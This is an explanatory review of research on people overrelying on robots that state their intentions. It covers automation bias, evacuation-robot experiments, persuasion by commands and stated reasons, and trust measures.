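# Overreliance on robots that state their intentions, and the comparison with drivers who follow GPS routes

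## What does it mean to rely too much on a robot that states its intentions?

Overreliance on a robot means acting on what it does or says when it is wrong and the person could have done better. The problem is older than robots, since pilots and ships' crews have followed faulty instruments into accidents. But many robots also use speech, lights, movement or a path drawn on the floor to signal what they are about to do or to prompt people to do something. People often follow these signals, much as some drivers follow GPS directions down the wrong road.

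In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) describe a virtual reality scene they built, in which a participant follows a guide robot through a university building. On the way, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Then shots ring out, a window shatters and students run, several of them escaping through nearby exits. The robot asks the participant to follow it, recommends hiding, and finally heads for a distant exit near the gunman, so anyone who follows it passes up the nearer exits. The robot has already told participants that they may roam freely and leave through any visible exit, so they have little reason to think the simulation obliges them to follow. In another simulation, a virtual fire staged by a team led from the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five people followed a robot into danger after seeing it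 get lost, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026).

### Trust, reliance and four possible outcomes

These people followed the robot, but that does not show that they trusted it, because following is an act and trust is a state of mind. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which an onlooker can see and count. In Lee and See's account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and intentions to acts, but other things can intervene along the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system without trusting it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build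 Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that people rely on language models to save time or effort, or just to find out what the models can do.

Reliance is not a fault in itself. Whether it is one depends on whether the robot happens to be right, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person follows | The person does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
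| **The robot is wrong** | Overreliance, if the person could have done better | Appropriate refusal |

Following the robot is a mistake only in the lower left cell, so a count of how many people followed it is not evidence of overreliance unless we know how good its guidance was. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, all the robot's advice during the shooting is poor. They call what they measure overtrust, but overreliance is the more exact word because they record behavior. Since the robot never gives good advice during the shooting, the experiment cannot show whether the same people would tell a good guide from a bad one.

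*Humans and automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse", which it traces largely to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A remedy for overreliance that only made people more suspicious would move some of them from misuse to disuse.

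People seldom know at the time which row of the table applies to them. Liu and Hiraoka (2019) make this point about partly automated cars in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*. Overtrust occurs there only when a driver trusts the system in a situation it cannot handle. The driver cannot fully know the system's limits, and the car cannot directly measure the driver's trust, so the driver usually recognises the overtrust afterwards. The table therefore classifies cases by outcome, not by whether following the robot was reasonable given what the person could see at the time. The robot's past record is relevant to that judgement.

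### Overtrust and calibration

Overtrust is an attitude that often leads to overreliance. Lee and See define it as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Wagner and Nayyar (2018), in *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust*, instead define it as trust that does not match the true risk of the situation or of the thing trusted. In the version that Holbrook and colleagues use, the person underestimates the harm that following the robot could cause, the chance that its recommendation is faulty, or both. If risk is the chance of a fault multiplied by the loss it would cause, someone who estimates each at half its true value will estimate the risk at a quarter of its true value.

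The second definition covers a case that the first can miss. Suppose a person knows that a guide robot takes a wrong turn one time in ten. On an ordinary tour, a wrong turn means a short detour, but in a burning building it may lead into a corridor full of smoke. A person who expects only a detour during the fire overtrusts the robot, even though they have judged its reliability correctly.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in what the machine can do produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the machine. For example, someone may have good reason to trust a robot to open a fire door but no reason to trust its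 choice of route.

### Two errors of automation bias

Psychologists had studied the case in the lower left cell for decades before guide robots appeared. They call it automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, over contrary evidence. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person acts on wrong advice, or an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the machine has not reported it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a commission error in a 1992 flight-simulator study, where an automated checklist directed pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. In an omission error, a pilot using autopilot may let the aircraft drift from its planned altitude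 because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter shows the change.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted on six other occasions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and only one student followed none.

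Over the whole session, the students with the aid still did better than those without it, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84, so relying on it helped overall. Asked afterwards, they put the accuracy of its directives at about 82 per cent, when the true figure was 94. Their estimates may have fallen as they discovered the errors, but they did not overestimate the aid's reliability, and they still followed its directives when the gauges showed otherwise. They relied on it too much without the overtrust one would expect to be the cause, which is a good reason to distinguish overreliance from overtrust.

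Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people never consult contrary evidence that is within easy reach, as when a participant in the virtual shooting never looks around for an exit. In the strong form, they are aware of the evidence and follow the machine anyway, as when a participant watches students escape through a nearby door and still goes with the robot. Both forms require that contrary evidence be available, so someone whom a robot leads astray through an unfamiliar, unmarked corridor, with nothing else to go by, is unlucky rather than showing automation bias.

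### How robots show what they intend

The warnings in Skitka's experiment appeared in one corner of a screen, but a robot has a body, which gives its designers many more ways to convey a message. An intention signal is anything a robot uses to show what it will do next or to ask a person to do something. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and counted 172 such signals. Just over half (93) showed what the robot would do next. Another 39 showed its state, such as whether it was active or which objects its sensors had detected, 27 gave instructions, and 13 only drew someone's attention before a movement.

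The instructions are commands in a broad sense, including nonverbal ones. One robot asks a person to press a lift button that it cannot press itself, and another nods its head to get someone to follow. An announcement concerns the robot's own next move, as when a robot tells a person that it is about to touch them, or displays the number of the bin it will reach into next. Unlike a command, it leaves people to work out their own response. The difference matters because automation bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action instead of just supporting the person's analysis, as Jovchevski and colleagues note from earlier research.

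A stated reason, by contrast, is what a robot says about why it acts as it does. Robots often give a reason and announce an action together. In the comparison condition of the virtual shooting, which shows how people behave without a robot's advice, the robot says "There is an emergency, I will power down" and becomes inactive. The first half is a reason and the second an announcement. A listener can check the announcement within seconds by watching the robot. The reason may be much harder to check, and even a true reason can fail to make the announced action sensible.

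Robots can also signal their intentions with few or no words. Engineers can design movements that reveal their goal early, which is called legible motion. For example, an arm reaching for one of two cups may take a slightly longer path that soon rules out the other cup. Lights can flash on one side of a mobile robot to show a turn, as on a car, or a coloured strip can show how far it still has to go. Observers have to know what these lights mean and connect them with the surroundings. A projected path avoids that second step because it lies on the floor the robot will cross. Augmented reality, which overlays graphics on a person's view of the real world, can similarly show where a robot arm will move; one system draws a translucent red sphere around that space. Automated vehicles can carry external displays that use lights, text or symbols to show pedestrians what the vehicle intends to do.

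Engineers add these signals for good reasons. A person who takes an object from a robot's gripper has to know where and when it will arrive. A person and a robot who meet in a corridor avoid a collision more easily if the robot moves to one side and shows its path in advance. In one study in the review, projected signals from a mobile robot let people choose safer walking routes and come closer to the robot without triggering its safety shutdown. The largest group of signals, 94 of the 172, addressed observers, who supervise the robot and must be ready to take over. They need to see the planned path in order to stop the robot before it hits something. Intention signals therefore help observers refuse a robot's plan, and there is no reason to suppose that signalling in itself makes people too compliant.

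### Predictable and correct

All these purposes require the robot to signal accurately what it will do. A turn light that flashes on the wrong side is worse than no light. But an accurate signal is not evidence that the robot's plan is good. In the virtual shooting, the robot proposes to lead the participant to a particular exit and sets off towards it. The participant could predict its path perfectly and still end up near the gunman.

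Theories of trust do not always distinguish between whether people can predict a machine and whether it does its job correctly. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) explains trust as a sense of control over a machine, which comes from precise beliefs about how it will behave in relation to one's own actions. This may well describe how people come to feel safe working beside a robot. If so, a person could trust a robot because it behaves as expected, whether or not what it does serves the person's goal. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) treat the two as separate stages in how people come to trust automation. Trust first depends on an accurate mental model that lets the operator understand and predict the system, and then on the system's ability to perform its tasks correctly.

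Whether a robot's stated intention is enough depends on what the person needs to know. Someone who crosses a warehouse in front of a robotic forklift mainly wants to know where it is going, and a path projected on the floor provides almost all of that information. They can see whether the path crosses their own and step aside. Someone who follows a robot out of a burning building needs to know whether the route leads to safety, which even an accurate arrow on the floor can't show. They have to judge that from other evidence, such as an exit sign, the smell of smoke, or the direction in which other people are running.

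## Does a robot get its way more often when it says what it intends?

A robot can get its way more often by saying what it intends, though much depends on what it says. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), people carried a table with a robot that pulled the other way. When the robot could only pull, 60 per cent of them adopted its way of doing the job. When it could also tell them which way to turn the table, all of them did. When it could say that it thought it knew the best way, 79 per cent did. Most other experiments on robots that state their intentions asked people what they thought of the robot but did not record how people behaved, and opinions and behaviour do not always change together.

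### A table that will not move until both partners agree

The participants worked online, watching video clips of HERB, a mobile robot that can grasp and carry things, and clicking buttons to turn the table clockwise or counterclockwise. Each participant and the robot had to get the table out of a room, with the robot facing either the door or the room. Facing the door was better because the robot's forward-facing sensor could then detect the exit, which let the robot avoid collisions. The participants did not know this, and the researchers nudged them towards the worse arrangement by telling them that the table started out turned slightly that way, which made that arrangement look closer. If the person and the robot tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it did not move.

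The researchers recruited 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them 50 cents each. They dropped anyone who already preferred the robot's arrangement, failed an attention check or left data incomplete, which left 151. Each person did the task twice with one of three versions of the robot. The first version only pulled. The second could also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". The third could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", which is a very weak reason, since it contains nothing a listener could check.

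In pilot studies, some people wanted to do the job their own way, and when the robot did not adapt, they lost trust in it and hesitated to work with it again. So in all three cases the robot estimated during the task how likely its partner was to give way, and gave way itself when holding out longer was not worth the delay.

### How the robot estimates whether a person will give way

The robot models its partner with two numbers. Adaptability, written α, is the probability that a person who is pulling against the robot will switch to the robot's direction at the next step. Compliance, written c, is the probability that they will switch after a command. The numbers are separate because someone who resists the robot's pull may still follow a command. Each number can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and stays the same throughout the task.

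The robot cannot observe either number directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible value and revises these probabilities after every move. Suppose it starts with no information and gives each value of α a probability of 0.20. It pulls clockwise, and the person goes on pulling counterclockwise. A person with adaptability α does this with probability 1 − α, so the new probability of each value is

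b′(α) = (1 − α) × b(α) ÷ S

where b(α) is the old probability and S is the sum of all five products, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Here S is 0.50.

| Adaptability α | Old probability | Chance of refusing, 1 − α | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
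| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

One refusal rules out a perfectly adaptable partner and makes a stubborn one twice as likely. The average of α falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The robot has not yet given a command, so its estimate of compliance does not change. If that estimate also started out evenly spread, its average is still 0.50. If the robot now gives a command and the person switches, the same calculation with c in place of 1 − α raises the average compliance to 0.75.

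These estimates determine whether the robot speaks. In the model, the better arrangement is worth 20 points and the worse one 15, and each step of delay reduces the value by a tenth. If the robot gives way at once, it gets 15. If it tries once more, it gets 18 if it succeeds and 13.5 if it fails and then gives way. Trying again is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in three. After the refusal in the table, another pull has a one in four chance of working and a command has a one in two chance, so the robot should speak. The real planning program calculates more than one step ahead, but it uses the same values and probabilities.

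Nikolaidis and colleagues based the robot's starting probabilities on a preliminary study instead of making them equal. In that study, they divided the number of times each person switched by the number of disagreements or the number of commands. Most people who received a command switched straight away, so the robot began the main experiment with a high estimate of compliance.

The sentence "I think I know the best way of doing the task" has a different role in the model. The designers expected it to make people more adaptable in general, without telling them which way to turn. To measure this effect, they had people do one round with a silent robot, then another in which the robot began with the sentence and aimed for the opposite arrangement. Most people became fully adaptable, though some of the stubborn ones did not change. But everyone heard the sentence after a round of practice, so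 the practice may have produced part of the change. That may be why the sentence later had less effect than the model predicted.

### What the command added

The command version did significantly better than the other two. The gap between 79 and 60 per cent was not statistically significant, so the main experiment does not show whether the general claim to know best had any effect.

These percentages compare three ways of running the robot, but many participants in the speaking conditions never heard it speak because they gave way after the first tug. Only people who held out heard the command, and for them it was also one more attempt before the robot gave up. Some of the command's success may therefore come from the extra attempt. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the robot that claimed to know best also made an extra attempt and still did worse.

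Nikolaidis and colleagues suspected that "I think" sounded weak, so in a follow-up they had the robot tell 52 new participants, "I know the best way of doing the task." Ninety per cent adapted, which was not significantly more than the original 79 per cent. In the 2018 journal version, they added a second follow-up, also with 52 people, in which the robot gave a concrete reason: "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera." Ninety-four per cent adapted, significantly more than the original 79 per cent.

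They conclude that a concrete explanation works where a bare claim does not. The evidence is less clear, because only two people separate the sentence that passed the significance test from the one that failed it (90 per cent of 52 people is 47, and 94 per cent is 49). Both follow-ups also reused the earlier "I think" group for comparison, and neither included a new group with a silent robot. Even the bare claim probably persuades some people, since both results are far above the 60 per cent for the silent robot.

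The participants' comments are better evidence that the reason mattered. One explained that they had chosen the other direction before they learned about the camera. People who heard only the robot's claim to know best were more inclined to dispute it. "He thinks that he knows better than me," one wrote, and another wondered whether the robot had been "programmed to oppose me". Those who received a command often supplied their own reason, for example that the robot "wanted to see the doorway", which was correct although the robot had not told them. People seem to question a robot's claim to know best, but to assume there is a good reason when it just tells them to turn the table clockwise.

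### Compliance without more trust

After each round, participants rated the statement "The robot is trustworthy" from 1 to 5. Ratings of the silent robot and the commanding robot were equivalent to within half a point, although the commanding robot got its way with everyone and the silent robot with only 60 per cent. This is what one would expect if reliance can change while trust stays the same. The evidence is not strong, because a single question measures trust only roughly and many people in the command group had never heard the robot speak, which would weaken any effect on their ratings.

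The test did not show that ratings of the robot that said it thought it knew best were equivalent to those of the silent robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues interpret this as a loss of trust, but a failed equivalence test does not show that ratings fell, since they may have varied too much to tell. The camera explanation seemed to raise trust compared with "I think I know", but the difference was not significant.

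The study doesn't show overreliance either. The researchers designed the task so that the robot's plan was the better one, so the people who gave way moved from underreliance to appropriate reliance. But they were deferring to the robot, because they changed course without knowing that its plan was better and, in the command condition, without hearing a reason. They might have followed a bad plan just as readily. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with a robot that argues for the worse arrangement.

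Participants also had little to lose by giving way. Nothing happened until the partners agreed, and the participants earned a flat fee, so anyone who only wanted to finish had a reason to go along. In an emergency, a person who follows a robot may be harmed by its mistakes.

### A robot at a locked door

People comply with a robot's request much less often when they can walk past it. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, placed a small wheeled robot at the entrances of two Harvard student residences, where it asked passers-by "Would you let me in?" A hidden operator controlled it. The doors had signs against letting others follow residents in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email warning about thieves who got in that way. Of 16 people who came by alone, only three let the robot in.

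The researchers then dressed the robot up as a courier for an invented company, Robot Grub. It carried a large box of cookies in a clear container with the company's name on it, and after its request it added "I am making a delivery". This time, 16 of 21 people let it in. Many people who met the plain robot told interviewers they could not work out what it was for, but nobody who met the courier gave this as a reason.

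Giving the robot an apparent purpose raised its success rate from 19 to 76 per cent, but the spoken sentence was only one part of the disguise. The cookies and the company name may account for most of the increase. Testing the sentence alone would require having the plain robot say it.

Being in a group had an effect of similar size. Ten of 14 groups let the plain robot in, and eight of ten let in the courier. People in groups may have felt reassured by the others or had more fun with the robot. One participant admitted to helping the courier inside only to share a video of it on Snapchat. Booth and colleagues count every case of letting the robot in as overtrust, but this person was not relying on anything the robot had said.

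Still, the residence doors are a better place to look for overreliance than the table. The delivery company did not exist, and the robot carried a camera. Residents who opened the door because they believed in the delivery acted on a false statement when they could easily have left the door shut. In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned the danger of a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped the robot anyway. Some mentioned it only in the interview afterwards, when the researchers asked about concerns, so it may not have been on their minds when they opened the door.

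As with the table, average trust hardly differed between the conditions. On a five-point scale of trust in autonomous systems, lone participants averaged 3.10 after meeting the plain robot and 3.06 after meeting the courier, although the courier got in four times as often. Across all trials, people who reported more trust were somewhat more likely to have helped. But they gave their ratings after the encounter, so helping the robot may have improved their opinion of such machines.

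The two experiments seem to conflict on how well a plain request works, probably because their settings differed. The person at the table had already agreed to work with the robot, could not finish without it, and could see its purpose from the start. The resident had no obligation to the robot and did not know why it was asking to come in unless it stated its purpose.

### Admitting a limitation

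A robot that needs help can also tell people what it cannot do. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, showed 364 people a 90-second video of a robot guiding a visitor through a building. The robot could not operate the lift, so in every version it asked the visitor to press the buttons. Depending on the version, it added a limitation ("I can't quite reach the buttons"), an intention (the visitor should press the button "to call the lift"), both, or neither. "Intention" here means the purpose behind the request.

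Viewers liked the robot more when it stated its limitations, giving it an average of 3.77 on a five-point scale against 3.24 when it didn't. Stating its intentions had a smaller effect, 3.60 against 3.40. Only stating limitations made viewers more willing to use the robot, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and a further analysis attributed this to their liking it more. Neither kind of statement changed how trustworthy or competent viewers thought the robot was.

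When the robot stated its intentions but not its limitations, the statements even made the situation slightly less clear, although they were meant to explain it. Perhaps viewers who heard only that pressing a button would call the lift wondered why the robot did not press it. The limitation explained why, and viewers could see for themselves that the robot had no way of reaching the panel.

The title overstates what the experiment showed, since no participant had the chance to assist a robot. The willingness scale measured whether viewers thought the robot seemed fun to use and whether they would use it in an unfamiliar building. The sentences stating the robot's limitations were also friendlier, such as "good thing you're here to do that for me", so friendliness may explain some of the effect. Cameron and colleagues describe the comparison as one between a friendly robot and a capable one.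 A field test at a real lift would be needed to show that people press the buttons for a robot because it admits a limitation.

### Before, during or after the action

People trusted an automated car more, and preferred it, when it explained its actions before taking them, according to *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019). The University of Michigan study put 32 people in a driving simulator with a car that handled all the driving. Each person experienced four versions of the car: one explained nothing, one explained its action beforehand, one explained it afterward, and one let the person approve or reject the action after hearing the explanation.

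Du and colleagues expected an early explanation to also lower people's anxiety and mental workload, because it removes uncertainty and gives them time to prepare. Neither changed, so the advantage of speaking first is better supported than their theory of why it helps. The car needed no help, so participants had little opportunity to rely on it too much or too little, except in the version where they could reject its plans.

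An earlier simulator study by Koo and colleagues in 2015, which Du and colleagues summarise, did measure driving. Before it acted, the car announced what it was doing (that it was braking, for instance), gave the reason ("There is an obstacle ahead"), or did both. Drivers liked the reason alone best, but they drove most safely when they got both and least safely when they got only the announcement. The poor result for the announcement alone does not contradict the success of commands at the table, because a driver who hears only that the car is braking still has to work out why and decide how to respond.

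*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations given during a robot's action with explanations given afterward. In the study, 150 people watched two videos of a robot trying to open a medicine bottle, one in which it succeeded and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos. A second also saw the robot's planned steps, such as grasp, push and twist, displayed as it worked. A third saw a display of the forces on its gripper, and a fourth saw both displays. A fifth read a short text at the end of each video summing up why the robot had succeeded or failed. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They also watched a new attempt with no explanation and tried to predict each of the robot's next moves from eight options. The averages are in the paper's supplement.

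| What people saw with the video | Trust out of 100 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48% |
| Planned steps, live | 81.9 | 64% |
| Forces on the gripper, live | 75.7 | 54% |
| Both live displays | 82.6 | 64% |
| Text summary afterwards | 70.1 | 59% |

Trust rose significantly only in the two groups that saw the planned steps as the robot worked. The summary did not raise trust at all, even though its readers predicted the robot's moves significantly better than people who had seen only the video. Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction as a second measure of trust, but this result suggests that the two are different. The summary differed from the live display in format and level of detail as well as timing, so timing may not be the only reason it failed to raise trust.

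All five groups watched the same robot succeed once and fail once. The live display of its planned steps raised trust by about ten points without making the robot any better at opening bottles. Whether this made people's trust more or less accurate depends on how often the robot really succeeds, which the ratings don't measure. The display came from the robot's planning program, which was the easiest part of the system to follow, but the robot's sense of touch was more useful for the bottle with the hardest lock.

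### Putting a planned movement into words

In these experiments, people wrote the robot's lines or designed its displays in advance. Language models can now write the lines from the robot's own plan. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a camera image and a list of points the robot's hand will move through, with the speed and force at each point. The system divides the movement wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact begins or ends, or the hand pauses for more than two seconds. It then draws each part of the path on the image. One model generates a description of the marked image, and a second turns that description into a sentence for the user.

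Before one movement with a washcloth, the robot said "I'm now moving from your left wrist to your left elbow" and asked the person to hold their arm steady. It started each sentence slightly before the movement it described. The system combines announcements with commands because tasks such as feeding depend on the person doing the right thing at the right time.

Sixteen people tried two robots that simulated bathing and shaving their arms and fed them with a spoon. They compared a robot that spoke in full sentences with a silent one and with one that only said which part of the body it was moving towards. When the robot spoke in full sentences, people felt more confident that they could predict its next action, said they better understood what it was going to do, and found its instructions clearer. The differences were significant on every question.

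But these were the participants' own impressions. Unlike Edmonds and colleagues, the researchers did not test whether people predicted the robot's movements better. They also did not test whether people held still or opened their mouths at the right moment, or measure trust, comfort or perceived safety. The sentences closely matched the robot's plans in an automatic check of whether each sentence followed from a full description of the plan. But this check covered only the accuracy of the announcement, and the system would describe a plan to press too hard on someone's arm as fluently as a sensible one.

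### Changes in behaviour and changes in ratings

| Signal | What people did | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| Command in a shared task (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | All adapted, against 60% with a silent robot | Same trust |
| Claim to know the best way (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | 79% adapted, not significantly more than with a silent robot | Doubts about the claim |
| Concrete reason (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | 94% adapted, against 79% with "I think I know" | No significant rise in trust |
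| Apparent delivery purpose (Booth and colleagues) | 76% of lone passers-by opened the door, against 19% | Almost the same trust |
| Stated limitation (Cameron and colleagues) | Not measured | More liking and willingness to use, same trust |
| Stated purpose of a request (Cameron and colleagues) | Not measured | Slightly more liking, same trust and willingness |
| Explanation before a car acts (Du and colleagues) | Not measured | More trust and preference |
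| Planned steps shown live (Edmonds and colleagues) | Better predictions; reliance not measured | More trust |
| Text summary afterwards (Edmonds and colleagues) | Better predictions; reliance not measured | Same trust |
| Planned movement in words (Wang and colleagues) | Not measured | Clearer communication; trust not measured |

People changed what they did in three cases: when a robot they were already working with gave a command, when a robot gave a concrete reason for its plan, and when a robot they didn't know made a request that seemed to have a purpose. The evidence is strongest for commands. Trust did not rise measurably in any of these cases, so a designer who relied on trust questionnaires to detect excessive compliance would probably have missed it.

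The live display of planned steps and the early explanation from a car raised trust, and the admission of a limitation made people like a robot more. These disclosures may well change behaviour too, but the researchers did not give people a chance to follow the machine or refuse. The direction of any change is hard to guess, since a person who sees a robot's next steps may go along more easily or may spot a mistake in time to object.

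Questionnaires can also miss changes in trust. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, measured trust indirectly by giving people a second task to do while they supervised a robot. This measure picked up changes that the same people's survey answers did not. The effect of an explanation faded over repeated trials, so the results from the table and the residence doors should be treated with caution, because people there dealt with the robot only once or twice.

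When a robot said "I think I know the best way", the claim did not reliably change people's behaviour or trust, though a larger experiment might well find that it persuades some people. When a robot asked someone to press a lift button, stating the purpose of the request had no clear effect on trust or willingness to use the robot, and by itself it made the situation slightly more confusing.

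## Do people keep following a robot that has already failed when their safety is at stake?

Many people keep following a robot after it has failed, but the share varies greatly with the situation. In a staged building fire in 2016, all 26 participants in the main experiment followed a guide robot, although half of them had seen it lose its way minutes before. In a virtual-reality study reported in December 2026, 59 per cent of participants followed a robot past safe exits and towards fire or gunfire after it had admitted two wrong turns. In an online maze, however, one failure led about half of a robot's users not to use it the next time. When a simulated crowd ran the other way, only 12 per cent of people went with a robot that had guided them badly and did not explain why they should follow it now. None of these emergencies was real, so some participants may have followed the robot because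 they felt safe or thought the experimenters wanted them to.

### A staged fire in a real building

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real building with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. The robot was brightly coloured and had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. A hidden researcher controlled it, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Participants did not know the study's real purpose. The robot led each of them to a conference room, but it guided half of those in the main experiment badly. According to the institute, it entered the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before it reached the right one. In the conference room, participants filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article.

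The researchers then filled the hallway with smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the conference room door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building rather than the doorway they had come in through a few minutes earlier, which had exit signs. The researchers expected people to ignore the robot if they had seen it fail, but all 26 followed it.

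Only about 13 people had seen the robot guide badly. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about one time in 18. The earlier failure therefore probably didn't put off a large share of people, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Following the robot may not have been a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway people had come in through, so an exit at the back might have looked safer even to someone who had little trust in the robot. But the institute points out that people in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, so those who followed the robot seem to have gone against a strong habit. People followed the robot whether it had guided them well or badly beforehand. If their reliance had matched its record, at least some of those who saw it go round in circles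 would have hesitated.

### Sixteen more participants and a dark room

The researchers also ran small exploratory trials with other kinds of failure, which brought the total to 42 people. For several participants, the robot stopped on the way, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. During the emergency, it pointed six others to a dark room with furniture in the doorway. The institute's release gives only the total of 42 and quotes Robinette as saying "all of the volunteers followed the robot's instructions", which is true only of the 26 in the main experiment.

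In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette says that of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Gizmodo reports what the dark-room group did. Subtracting that group and the main experiment from the totals gives the figures for the other ten people.

| Group | People | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Left by the marked exit |
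|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot pointed to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other exploratory trials | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| All participants | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

The dark room is the clearest case of overreliance in the experiment, because the robot's advice was plainly bad and the marked exit was available. Two of the six people squeezed past a couch to enter the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left the way they had come. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. Robinette, Li and colleagues correctly write that most people in this trial did not choose to leave safely by the way they had entered, but only a third followed the robot's directions.

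Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the difference from the main experiment suggests that people paid more attention to a mistake they could see than to one they remembered. The institute also reports that participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

### Mazes in which people gave up on the robot

The researchers were surprised partly because people in their computer simulations had reacted to failure in the opposite way. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked online workers to find the exit of a virtual maze that looked like an office. Each person did two rounds in different mazes and chose before each one whether to have a robot guide. In the first round, the robot went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before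 finding it, or led the person to a wrong corner and stopped. It performed just as well or badly in the second round, but participants did not know that it would.

In one version, participants could earn a one-dollar bonus, which shrank after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. In the other, the researchers asked participants to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they found the exit within 60 seconds. Anyone who kept following a robot that wandered for 90 seconds therefore died in the game. The researchers then compared the 90 people in each version who had accepted the robot in the first round.

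| Version | Used the robot again after good guidance | Used it again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Money bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Simulated emergency | 97% | About 50% |

The 13-point difference in the bonus version was not statistically significant. Yet the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 points after bad guidance, so many went on using a robot they no longer trusted. Some wrote that they were curious, and others that the robot still did better than they would have alone. In the emergency version, reported trust also fell by 53 points, but use of the robot fell too. Fewer people accepted the robot in the first place (70 per cent, compared with 85 per cent in the bonus version), and many said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine.

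Robinette and colleagues conclude that people act on their distrust when they feel their survival is at risk. The emergency robot also had waving arms and a sign, unlike the robot in the bonus version, so risk was not the only difference between the two versions. But the drop from 97 to about 50 per cent does not depend on that comparison, and it is strong evidence that a failure can make people stop following a robot.

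One possible reason nobody abandoned the robot in the staged fire is that its earlier failure was less serious than the one in the maze. Participants in the maze lost their imaginary lives in the same task they were about to repeat, whereas the robot's detour to the conference room only wasted a little time. Another is that participants in the maze had to say whether they wanted the robot before the clock started, so declining it was an ordinary choice. Nobody put that question to the people in the building, who opened a door, saw smoke, and found a lit-up robot already pointing the way.

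People also have to notice a failure before they can hold it against the robot. In pilot tests for the mazes, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another robot kept running into a wall, and participants did not realise anything had gone wrong. The researchers dropped both kinds of failure from the main experiments, but a few people whom the robot had misled in the first round still did not think it had performed badly.

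A robot can also persuade people to follow it again. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested apologies, promises to do better and additional reasons for trust with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. These statements repaired trust only when the robot made them as it asked people to follow it again. This is worrying because an apology or a promise does not improve the robot's next route.

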